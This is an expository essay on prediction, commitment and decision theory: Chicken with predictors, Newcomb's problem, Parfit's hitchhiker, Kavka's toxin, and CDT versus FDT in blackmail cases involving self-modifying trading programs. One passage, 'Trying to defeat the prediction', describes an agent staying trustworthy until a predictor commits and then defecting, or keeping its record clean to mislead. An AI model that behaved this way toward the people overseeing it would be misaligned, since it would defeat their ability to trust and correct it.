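An opponent that adapts over time can lose in much the same way as one that predicts. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports simulations of Chicken between programs that learn from experience. When two simple learners play, one ends up always going straight and the other always swerving. A learner that anticipates how its opponent will adapt can push the pair towards the outcome it prefers. In two of the simulations, one learner mostly went straight while the other ended up swerving almost every time.

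### Games in which foresight helps both sides

In Chicken, the correctly predicted outcome that one player likes best is bad for her opponent. Brams and Kilgour found eight games in which the correctly predicted outcome she prefers also suits him, but standard theory does not lead the players to it. In three of these games, she has a dominant strategy that leads to an equilibrium both players dislike. The other five have no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

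One of the three games represents the conflict between Israel and Iran from 2012 to 2015, when Israel was threatening to attack Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran's payoff is listed first.

| | Israel does not attack | Israel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Iran does not develop weapons** | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **Iran develops weapons** | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Developing weapons is better for Iran whatever Israel does. But Israel would then attack, and Iran would get a payoff of 2 and Israel 3, when they could have had 3 and 4. Now suppose Israel predicts Iran's choice with accuracy *p* and attacks only if it predicts that Iran will develop weapons. Iran expects 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, if it holds back, and 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, if it develops them. Holding back is better when *p* is above three quarters. Brams and Kilgour suggest that Israel had good intelligence and Iran knew it, and that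 this made the 2015 agreement possible.

Their model of the Cuban missile crisis is one of the five games without a stable pair of actions. The Soviet Union prefers to keep its missiles if the United States imposes a blockade (a payoff of 4 against 3) and to withdraw them if it launches an air strike (2 against 1). The United States prefers a blockade if the missiles are leaving and an air strike if they are staying. The Soviets therefore have a reason to withdraw if the Americans can predict their choice with a probability above 0.5, which is slightly better than random. This threshold rises to 0.78 if keeping the missiles under a blockade gives the Soviets a payoff of 9 instead of 4.

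These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Brams and Kilgour chose the payoffs from their own reading of the history, and they accept that economic sanctions also moved Iran. The Cuban case also departs from the model, in which the Soviets must choose without knowing what the Americans have predicted or done. In 1962 the Soviets could see the blockade. With these payoffs, a Soviet government that took the blockade as the Americans' final move would have kept its missiles. Brams and Kilgour rightly answer that the Americans had left an air strike open, but this suggests that the Soviets may have withdrawn because of what the Americans threatened to do next, not because the Americans could foresee their choice.

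### When the view is slightly blurred

A perfect predictor is in the same position as a player who watches the other move first. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage, so a nearly perfect view doesn't work nearly as well as a perfect one. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, analyses Bagwell's example by computer. The example's payoffs fit a story about two firms, one of which moves first.

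| | He holds back | He expands |
|---|---|---|
| **She produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **She produces less** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If a producer's rival sees her output exactly before choosing his own, she produces a lot, he produces less, and her payoff is 5. If he sees nothing, she produces less, because that is better for her whatever he does. He produces more, and her payoff is 4.

Suppose instead that he gets a report of her output that is correct 99 percent of the time, and that he is certain she will produce a lot. If the report says she produced less, he concludes it is mistaken and holds back anyway. But she can then produce less and collect 6, so he can't reasonably be certain that she will produce a lot. In the only equilibrium where neither of them randomises, she produces less and he ignores the report.

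Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomise. Suppose she produces a lot 99 percent of the time. Because she sometimes produces less, he has a reason to read the report. A report that she produced less is as likely to be true as false, because she produces less 1 percent of the time and reports are wrong 1 percent of the time. After such a report, neither reply is better for him, so he can hold back a little under half the time. If he does, and always holds back when the report says she produced a lot, she is indifferent between her two actions and her average payoff is 4.99.

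Turocy found that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time. Brams and Kilgour's formula gives the same threshold for her payoffs, since Δ₁ is 3 and Δ₂ is 1.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one that favours the first mover. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) covers games with more than two players. It shows that, outside special cases, at least one of the outcomes that backward induction allows without noise remains nearly unchanged when commitments are observed with a little noise. By contrast, Schlag (2001) reports that almost all of a wide range of learning and evolutionary processes allow the equilibrium in which moving first brings no advantage.

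Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this by having students play a game with the same structure for money, with a new opponent every round. With a 1 percent chance of a wrong report, 13 of 20 first movers took the committed action in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With a 10 percent chance, the number rose from 7 to 14 of 20 over the same rounds, and in a longer session with 11 first movers it rose from 3 to 9 over ten rounds. Second movers largely believed the reports, failing to yield in only 16 of the 212 cases where a report said the first mover had committed. The samples are small, but Bagwell's pure equilibrium described play only in the early rounds with a 10 percent chance of error.

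Bagwell reaches a different result from Brams and Kilgour because they assume different things about the second player. Brams and Kilgour's second player acts on his prediction whatever else he believes. Bagwell's weighs a report of the first player's move against what he already expects, and disregards it if he is sure. His belief about her can be right every time and still give her no influence over him, because it would have been the same if she had acted differently. She can influence him only if his belief changes with her choice, and a single spy's report may not make it do so. If his judgement already takes all his evidence into account, it changes with her choice only if a different choice would have changed some of that evidence, and that would have changed his mind.

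Bagwell's result is less damaging to her in Chicken. The pure equilibria with noisy observation are the same as those with no observation, and these include the one in which she goes straight and he swerves. But that outcome is no longer guaranteed, because there is now also an equilibrium in which he is so sure she will swerve that if he sees her wheel land on the road, he assumes he saw wrong.

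### Foreknowledge and freedom

A person doesn't lack a choice merely because an infallible predictor foresees what she will do. Since he is infallible, it is necessarily true that if he foresaw that she would go straight, she goes straight. It doesn't follow that she necessarily goes straight, and concluding that she has no choice confuses these two claims. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if a witness knows she went straight, she did, but nobody supposes that the witness left her unable to swerve.

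A prediction comes before the choice, so a fatalist can argue that the player cannot change it or anything that follows from it. The usual reply is that she could have chosen differently, and that the predictor would then have predicted that choice instead. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) builds a theory of games on this idea. Its players could have acted otherwise, but the others would have anticipated it, which the paper describes as "a weaker form of free will". Ordinary equilibrium analysis instead assumes that when one player considers changing her strategy, the others' expectations stay the same.

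Foreknowledge leaves both actions open to the agent being predicted, but it removes the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong about her. In Chicken, those are the crash and the outcome in which both swerve, and she is glad to give them up because driving straight now guarantees her a payoff of 4. In the game between Iran and Israel, they include the outcome Iran most wants, in which it develops weapons and Israel does not attack. Foresight constrains an agent that would profit from a mistake about what it is going to do. A predictor that is only 90 percent accurate makes that mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

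### Trying to defeat the prediction

An agent that would profit from a predictor's mistake has a reason to cause one, and the simplest way is to find out what the predictor expects and do the opposite. This requires no special freedom, since a one-line program can do it by reading a 0 or a 1 and printing the other. No prediction shown to the program beforehand can be correct, but a predictor who knows the program can show it a 0 and privately record that it will print a 1.

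In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that keeping the prediction secret is not always enough. A person who wanted to defy the predictor, had the same information and could calculate equally well could work out the prediction himself and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both would have time to finish calculating. The more the person calculates, the more the predictor must calculate to foresee the result, and vice versa. Either might have enough time to outthink some given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough time against each other.

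So there can be people whose choices a particular predictor can't foresee. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* cites a more general proof that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task. Neither point reveals much about how often prediction fails, and the thresholds above depend only on the success rate.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) presents a method for solving games in which players move in turn. The method rules out each outcome that some player would abandon on learning that everyone expected it, since predicting that outcome would be self-defeating. The players bring about the remaining outcome even though they know it in advance. For games in which everyone chooses once, *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* reports that a related method leaves at most one outcome, and in some games none.

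Randomising limits prediction, since a predictor can be right about a fair coin only half the time. The predictor may still know the odds. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) describes models of security patrols in which the attacker does. An agent that wants more trust than it deserves can exploit the difference between knowing the odds and knowing the result. Suppose Iran develops weapons with a probability just under one half, and Israel can foresee the probability but not the outcome. Israel's average payoff is slightly more than 2.5 if it doesn't attack and slightly less if it does, so it doesn't attack. Iran then averages nearly 3.5, instead of the 3 it would get by not developing weapons, and Israel averages about 2.5 instead of 4.

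An agent might instead plan to be trustworthy until the predictor has made up his mind, and then defect. This fails against a predictor who foresees her final choice, because he also foresees the change of mind. It can work against one who detects only her present intentions, or who relies on a record of past behaviour that she has kept clean for this purpose. If the agent is a program, a predictor who can read its code would find the instruction to switch.

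A predictor tested only on people with no reason to deceive him may seem far more accurate than he is. Suppose he correctly identifies 95 percent of those who will hold back but only half of those who plan to switch. With Iran's payoffs, switching is then slightly better, bringing 3.0 on average compared with 2.9 for holding back.

### What the predictor can do about it

The predictor in Chicken can bind himself too. If he throws his steering wheel away before she has settled on going straight, and she sees him do it, his foresight no longer harms him because he can't act on it. A penalty also works, like the house buyer's bet. If he must visibly forfeit 2 points for swerving, going straight is better for him whatever she does. She then gets 1 point for going straight and 2 for swerving, so she swerves. If a crash is worth −20 points instead of 1, the penalty must be more than 22. If she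 has already bound herself to going straight, either measure leads to a crash.

He can also decline to foresee her choice. If she sees him do this, they are back in ordinary Chicken. With a crash at −20, one equilibrium has each driver going straight in one race out of 23 on average. Each then averages about 2.96, which is much better for him than the 2 he gets with perfect foresight. But ordinary Chicken also has the equilibrium in which she goes straight and he swerves, which still gives him 2.

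*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, the first player's commitment loses its value if the second player has to pay even a little to observe her action. Equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if he couldn't observe it. If he is already confident of what she has done, he won't pay to check, so she can't influence him by doing something else. The result assumes full rationality, and commitment regains its value among players who make occasional mistakes.

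Brams's own remedy is to allow further moves. In what he later called the theory of moves, the players start at some outcome and take turns deciding whether to change their action. Suppose both drivers are swerving and each gets 3. If she switches to going straight, she gets 4 and he gets 2. He can then go straight too, which brings both down to 1. She would then do better to swerve again, which gives her 2 and him 4, and he would stop there. She can foresee that leaving the compromise would leave her with 2 instead of 3, so she keeps swerving.

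This reasoning suits conflicts that the parties can leave, such as a price war between firms, better than a crash, which drivers can't back out of. The reasoning also depends on who can hold out longer. *Omniscience and omnipotence* (Brams, 1982) studies players with either power and treats omnipotence as the ability to keep moving after the opponent has had to stop. A predictor with this ability could go straight, wait in the bad outcome until the other player gave way, and get a payoff of 4.

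Jordan (2023) objects in *Game theory and omniscience* that none of this resolves the paradox for normal games, in which each player chooses once. He argues that other divine properties are also liabilities in those games, though omniscience protects a player from some traps, such as when everyone tries to do what is best for the others and all end up worse off. The objection seems right for such games. Brams wrote that "new rules of the game may save" the all-knowing player, and a predictor who can't change the rules has to rely on his opponent not knowing how well he predicts.

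## Keeping a commitment when nothing enforces it

A driver with no steering wheel can't break her commitment, and a house buyer would lose $5,000 by breaking his. Many promises have neither kind of enforcement. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined such a case, known as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is stranded in the desert. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. Dying in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether she is lying.

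Suppose she reaches the city. Paying would now cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing, because the driver can't take her back to the desert. If she cares only about her own life and money, she seems to have no reason to pay. But if she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind.

If the driver is equally likely to err in either direction, a traveller who would pay loses $10,990 on average, since she pays $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and dies in the other. A traveller who wouldn't pay loses $990,000 on average. Being someone who pays is better even if the driver is right only 51 percent of the time. The traveller would gladly sign an enforceable contract in the desert if she could. Philosophers disagree about whether, without one, it is rational for her to pay once she reaches the city.

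### What three theories recommend

Newcomb's problem is the standard test of how theories of rational choice handle a predictor. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both, or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both.

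Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If she takes only the opaque box, it is 99 percent likely to be full, and she gets $990,000 on average. If she takes both, the opaque box is only 1 percent likely to be full, and she gets $11,000 on average, so she takes only the opaque box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act can't causally affect. Let *p* be her probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice can't change what is already in it, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. She therefore takes both, whatever *p* is. The predictor will usually have foreseen this, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

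Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which the agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, it makes no sense to imagine them giving different answers to the same sum. So when the agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it. Her expected payoffs are then the same as under EDT, and she takes one box.

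EDT and FDT differ when a choice is evidence about something that doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a trading program that assigns a 0.4 percent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program will pay if he asks it for $100 million. He sends it a message asking for the money only if either there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

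A program that follows EDT pays when it gets the message, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. A program with this policy loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. Programs that follow CDT or FDT refuse.

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if he expects her to leave the $1,000 when she sees that both are full. Suppose she sees the million. Under CDT she takes both boxes, and under EDT she does too, because her choice gives her no evidence about money she can already see. Under FDT she leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's choice has the same form, with the ride in place of the million. A traveller who follows EDT doesn't pay either, since she already knows she has been rescued.

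In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) distinguish the theories by writing down the average payoff each one maximises. *U* is the payoff, *d* is an act, *r* is a rule for choosing acts, and "do" means setting something from outside, so that only its effects change.

- EDT: E[*U* | act = *d*, observations]
- CDT: E[*U* | do(act = *d*), observations]
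- FDT: E[*U* | do(rule = *r*)]

Unlike CDT, FDT is updateless, meaning that it does not condition on what the agent has observed, and she follows the policy she would have chosen before making her observations. It also counts whatever a copy or model of the agent does as an effect of her rule, even if nothing physical connects them.

An agent could adopt the first change without the second. She would follow the policy that had the best causal effects when judged in advance, so she would pay the driver. But she would still defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of herself, since her policy doesn't cause her copy's. The table's "updateless CDT" entries describe this agent, assuming she already had her policy when the predictor studied her.

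| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | Updateless CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | takes both | takes one | takes one | takes one |
| Newcomb, both boxes visibly full | takes both | takes both | takes one | takes one |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | keeps the money | keeps the money | pays | pays |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | defects | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Message about the scandal | refuses | pays | refuses | refuses |

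Wei Dai combined the two changes in 2009 in his updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write as if an FDT agent chose single acts, but they prefer a version in which she chooses whole policies. They think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### Intending to drink a toxin

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a purer version of the problem in 1983. A billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day and do no lasting harm. A reliable device detects whether she intends to drink it, and if she does, the money is in her account by morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. She may not use bets, contracts or hypnosis to force herself.

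Kavka thought she would probably fail to get the money. By tomorrow afternoon she will either have it or not, so she will have no reason to drink. She knows this tonight. The billionaire's offer gives her an excellent reason to intend to drink, but people can't simply decide to intend something they expect to have no reason to do.

Under CDT she doesn't drink. Under EDT she doesn't drink either if she has checked her account, but if she hasn't, drinking might be welcome evidence that the money is there. Under FDT, and for an updateless agent generally, she should drink if the intention the device detects at midnight reliably tracks what she will do the next day, because an agent whose reasoning ended in not drinking would not have intended to drink. If she could sincerely intend to drink and then change her mind, she should do that and keep the money.

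The driver in the hitchhiker problem raises the same issue, because detecting lies is different from predicting behaviour. A traveller who sincerely believes that she will pay, but is wrong about herself, passes the lie test and gets a free ride. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that the agents know what they would do on arrival. Real people often don't, so they can form sincere intentions more easily but are harder to rely on.

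Kavka had found a related problem in nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country can prevent an attack only by intending to retaliate, but retaliating after an attack would kill millions and achieve nothing. It may then be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Kavka argued that a fully rational and good leader couldn't form this intention, and might have to make herself worse to protect her country.

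The two cases differ in when the agent has to act on the intention. A woman who succeeds in intending to drink the toxin still has to drink it if she keeps to her intention, whereas a leader has to carry out her threat only if it fails. By then she has already lost what the threat was supposed to protect, and retaliating would only add to the damage.

The philosopher David Gauthier came to treat promises and threats differently for this reason. In the 1980s he held that if it was rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it was rational to carry it out. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he argued instead that an agent should keep to a plan only if she then does better than if she had never adopted it. Paying the driver passes this test, because the agent is alive and only $1,000 poorer. Drinking the toxin also passes, but retaliating after a failed threat doesn't. FDT doesn't apply this test,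 because it compares policies by their average results, including the cases in which the threat works.

### Dispositions that others can read

Gauthier's best-known account of keeping agreements, *Morals by Agreement* (1986), contrasts two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for her at each moment. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that acts which express a rational disposition are themselves rational.

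The first step works only if other people can detect the disposition. If nobody could tell the two types apart, a straightforward maximiser would get the same offers as a constrained one and could then cheat. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (4 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated) show how much translucency this takes. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*; otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, he successfully cheats her with probability *q*; otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser then averages 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and a straightforward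 one averages 1 + 3*rq*. Constraint pays if

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*).

When half the population is constrained, constrained people do better than cheats only if they recognise one another more than twice as often as cheats fool them. When only a tenth is constrained, they must recognise one another more than six times as often. An honest person among people who can't recognise honesty would do better by cheating, however firm her resolve.

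In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen also defended keeping to plans, but his argument relied less on other people's judgement. He distinguished a sophisticated chooser from a resolute one. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and rejects any plan she would abandon, unless she can bind herself to it. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then acts on it because it is her plan.

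A sophisticated traveller who can't bind herself dies in the desert. If she could bind herself for a $50 fee, she would reach the city but pay $1,050 in total. A resolute traveller pays $1,000 for the same ride. McClennen argues that a resolute person's earlier and later selves both do better than a sophisticated person's, so a person has reason to cooperate with herself over time. But once the traveller is in the city, she already has the benefit of her earlier self's promise and could do better still by breaking it.

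Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys ways to answer this. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a settled plan. That may explain why a sensible person doesn't reopen every decision, but it doesn't help a traveller standing at the cash machine and wondering whether to pay. Others evaluate ways of deliberating rather than single acts, and argue that it can be rational to follow a beneficial one even when it leads to an act against one's current preferences. This argument does apply at the cash machine, and it comes close to what FDT recommends.

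### Refusing a blackmailer who can predict

FDT also recommends refusing to give in to blackmail even when giving in would cost less, which is harder to accept than keeping a promise to a driver. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy trading program and writes a virus that would crash the market. A crash would cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the program can stop it. The researcher releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay.

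Once the virus is released, a program that follows CDT or EDT pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus. An updateless program chooses a policy of paying or refusing before it knows whether there is an attack. If its policy is to refuse and the researcher predicts this perfectly, he never attacks.

Soares and Fallenstein assume the researcher is very risk-averse and predicts perfectly, but the example also works with milder assumptions. If he attacks, he gains $100 million if the program pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't. If he cares only about his average payoff and expects payment with probability *x*, attacking is worth 100*x* − 150(1 − *x*) million dollars to him, so he attacks only if *x* is above 60 percent.

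Now suppose the attacker strikes whenever he predicts that the program will pay, and his predictions are wrong with probability *e*. A program that refuses is attacked with probability *e* and loses $150*e* million on average. One that pays is attacked with probability 1 − *e* and loses $100(1 − *e*) million on average. Refusing is better if *e* is below 0.4. At an error rate of 10 percent, refusing costs $15 million on average and paying costs $90 million.

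The threshold falls when the threat is much larger than the demand. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who asks for $1,000 and threatens to reveal something that would cost both sides $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer's rate of wrongly expecting payment is below 1 in 1,000, and paying if it is higher. So an FDT agent will sometimes pay, and an inaccurate blackmailer may get money that an accurate one wouldn't.

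In both examples the attack hurts the blackmailer as much as the victim, which makes him careful. Suppose the virus would cost the researcher only $10 million. He would attack whenever he thought the chance of payment was above about 9 percent. If half of all programs pay and his predictions are wrong 20 percent of the time, even a program he expects to refuse has a 20 percent chance of paying. He therefore attacks every program. A program that refuses now loses $150 million, while one that pays loses $100 million. A policy of refusing protects a program only if knowing about the policy would stop the attacker, and it may not stop one with little to lose.

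### When the blackmailer already has the original code

A program that follows CDT could try to solve this problem with an ordinary precommitment, by rewriting itself. If it expects somebody to study its code next week, it can change the code today so that it will refuse blackmail. CDT recommends the change because the decision to make it causally affects next week's prediction.

Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" changes the order of events. The researcher already has a copy of the program's original code, and the program knows this. It can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to attack. Because he knows about this option, he has to predict whether the program will use it.

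Under CDT, the program reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the researcher finds in its old code. If he concludes from that code that the program will rewrite itself to refuse, he won't attack, and the change is unnecessary. If he concludes that it won't, he will attack, and a program that has changed itself loses $150 million instead of $100 million. The change can't help and might cost $50 million, so the program leaves itself as it is. The researcher can follow the same reasoning from the old code, so he attacks. Soares and Fallenstein add that a program certain of the attack would pay $49 million to avoid being changed.

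A program that follows FDT treats the researcher's study of its code as another run of its own reasoning. If that reasoning leads it to rewrite itself, the researcher will see this when he studies the code, and he won't attack. The program therefore rewrites itself, or simply refuses without needing to rewrite itself first.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a program that will be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. The program's goals stay the same throughout, but CDT gives different advice before and after the copying. Under CDT, the program should rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, because the copy will inherit the change. Afterwards, it should leave itself alone, because a change would affect only one of the two players.

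A CDT agent that is free to improve itself would therefore learn to resist only predictions based on information that others gathered after it changed. It would remain vulnerable to anyone who had studied it earlier. For software, this may include its developers and anyone who stole the original code from them. An agent that is updateless but reasons causally also pays in retro blackmail.

### The argument from precommitment

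Yudkowsky and Soares give a short argument that CDT and EDT are wrong about the transparent boxes, and it applies equally to the hitchhiker:

1. If she knew in advance what she was going to face, it would be rational for her to bind herself to take one box.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to do it without being bound, provided that others can predict it.
3. So it is rational to take one box.

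The first premise holds under both CDT and EDT if she gets her warning before the predictor studies her. It fails under CDT if the warning comes later, as in retro blackmail. The premise also doesn't cover a traveller who never had a chance to think ahead. To include her, a defender of the argument has to appeal to a commitment that she would have made, and it is less clear why that commitment should govern what she does now.

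The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In its favour, the driver cares about a contract only because it makes payment more likely, so a traveller who will predictably pay without one gets the same ride and saves the lawyer's fee. This is a good reason to want to be such a traveller, but it doesn't show that the traveller should pay once she is in the city. A causal theorist can consistently recommend signing a contract in the desert, which causes the driver to rescue her, and reject paying in the city, which causes only the loss of $1,000.

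Causal theorists have defended this position since the 1970s. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that people who take one box end up richer simply because Newcomb's predictor rewards those he expects to be irrational, and David Lewis agreed. Simon Burgess (2004) accepts that a rational person would bind herself before the prediction, but would take both boxes if she hadn't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory of rational choice shouldn't advise people to stop using it as soon as they can.

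Parfit gives an example that counts against this reply. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily so irrational that threats don't influence him, so the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man says and does under its influence is still irrational. The example shows that useful dispositions can produce irrational acts, but not that paying the driver is irrational. The man's general indifference to threats deters the robber, and his ravings are a side effect, whereas the driver acts on his expectation of this very payment.

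Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the second box was full, but an FDT agent wouldn't need one. This principle is much more reliable for a person acting alone than for one whose opponents know what she will learn. In Chicken, foresight harms a driver because his opponent knows he has it, and he would pay to be rid of it without being irrational.

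Their main argument is that FDT agents get more of what they want. They accept that someone could rig a problem against any theory, for instance by paying $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, so they restrict the claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor cares only about how many boxes the agent takes, not how the agent decides. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, it seems unfair for a game to punish anyone who acts the way an FDT agent would, even though the punishment depends only on acts.

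### A dollar and a bomb

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) criticizes functional decision theory (FDT) using, among other examples, a person who has done something that would ruin him if it became public. He can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. FDT recommends that he refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane because the victim is already being blackmailed, even if being the kind of person who refuses might have prevented it.

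Schwarz argues that whether FDT agents do better depends on which people one compares. CDT agents do better among people already facing a blackmailer, but FDT agents may do better among people in general, because fewer blackmailers approach them. One commenter replied that situations where CDT wins are rarer than those where FDT wins. Schwarz answered that a theory should give good results in a wide range of problems, however they came about, though he added that he couldn't prove this was the right test. I think the exchange shows that the disagreement is about how to test a theory, since each side proposes a test that favours its own.

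Schwarz also gives a case in which following FDT seems to make people worse off generally. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he has a worse life than a man who follows CDT. One commenter objected that if every ancestor had to reason this way, the case would lead to an infinite regress. Schwarz replied that he had meant only that the father probably reasoned like the son.

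He suggests getting the benefits of resisting blackmail by changing what an agent wants instead of how it chooses. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit can follow CDT and still refuse to pay. In the virus example, a program would refuse if it disliked giving in by more than the equivalent of $50 million. If its designers gave it this dislike from the start, it would even be safe from retro blackmail, because the researcher would find the dislike in the original code. The drawback is that the program would also refuse when an attacker ignored this dislike.

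*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a harsher example. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the person to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the person to take the right one. If she had expected the person to take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. The person is the last one in the universe, so nobody will ever predict their choices again.

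FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death. This violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied that one should judge a policy by its expected results before the agent learns anything. Judged that way, taking the left box saves $100 almost every time, at a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning. That is worth the risk unless the agent values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. A comment under the critique compares her to a gambler who took excellent odds and lost. Unlike the gambler, though, she can still avoid the loss by taking the other box.

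Another comment points out that the answer depends on what the predictor's simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, a person who sees a bomb there knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent can take the right box. If the simulation saw a bomb, the person can't tell whether she is the simulation. Someone who cares only about her own fate would still take the right box, because the choice makes no difference to her if she is a simulation and saves her life if she is real. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, since it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Humans may well have such preferences, though the commenter saw little reason to build them into an AI.

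MacAskill also objects that FDT often fails to settle what to do, because its recommendation depends on whether a predictor is running or representing the agent's procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, because the prediction rests on a statistical pattern, though the predictor can still be right more often than not. The same doubt arises in the hitchhiker case if the driver judges honesty by a twitch in the traveller's face. FDT recommends paying only if the twitch depends on what the traveller would conclude by reasoning.

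It also isn't always clear when two things run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. Whether it does the same sums depends on what the sign means there. Schwarz adds that FDT asks an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no full theory of such suppositions, but answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may be false, and that people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them.

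MacAskill would keep CDT and apply it separately to acts and to dispositions. The best disposition may be to keep promises and refuse blackmail, even if some of the resulting acts are irrational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a post from the online community where FDT has most of its supporters, makes a similar separation. It attributes these recommendations to something like "cooperating with your past self" rather than to a theory of rational choice.

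Much of the dispute would then be about what to call rational, since both sides would raise a child or build a program to pay the driver. They would still disagree about a program that already exists. If a blackmailer copied its code yesterday, FDT gives the program a reason to acquire a better disposition today, but CDT does not.

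## Whether an agent can escape pressure by refusing to respond

A trading program that never pays blackmailers gives a blackmailer who knows this no reason to attack it. That suggests a general way to escape pressure, which is to stop responding to it. The argument has four premises:

1. A threat benefits the person who makes it only by changing what the target does.
2. An agent can make its response constant, so that it acts the same whether or not anyone threatens it.
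3. Others can foresee that its response is constant.
4. Others make threats only when they expect to benefit.

If all four are true, nobody threatens the agent.

The first premise is true of a mugger who only wants a wallet, but not of an attacker whose other potential victims are watching. If an extortionist burns down the shop of an owner who would never have paid, he may collect more from the other owners on the street. The premise also fails for attackers who enjoy doing harm or have little to lose.

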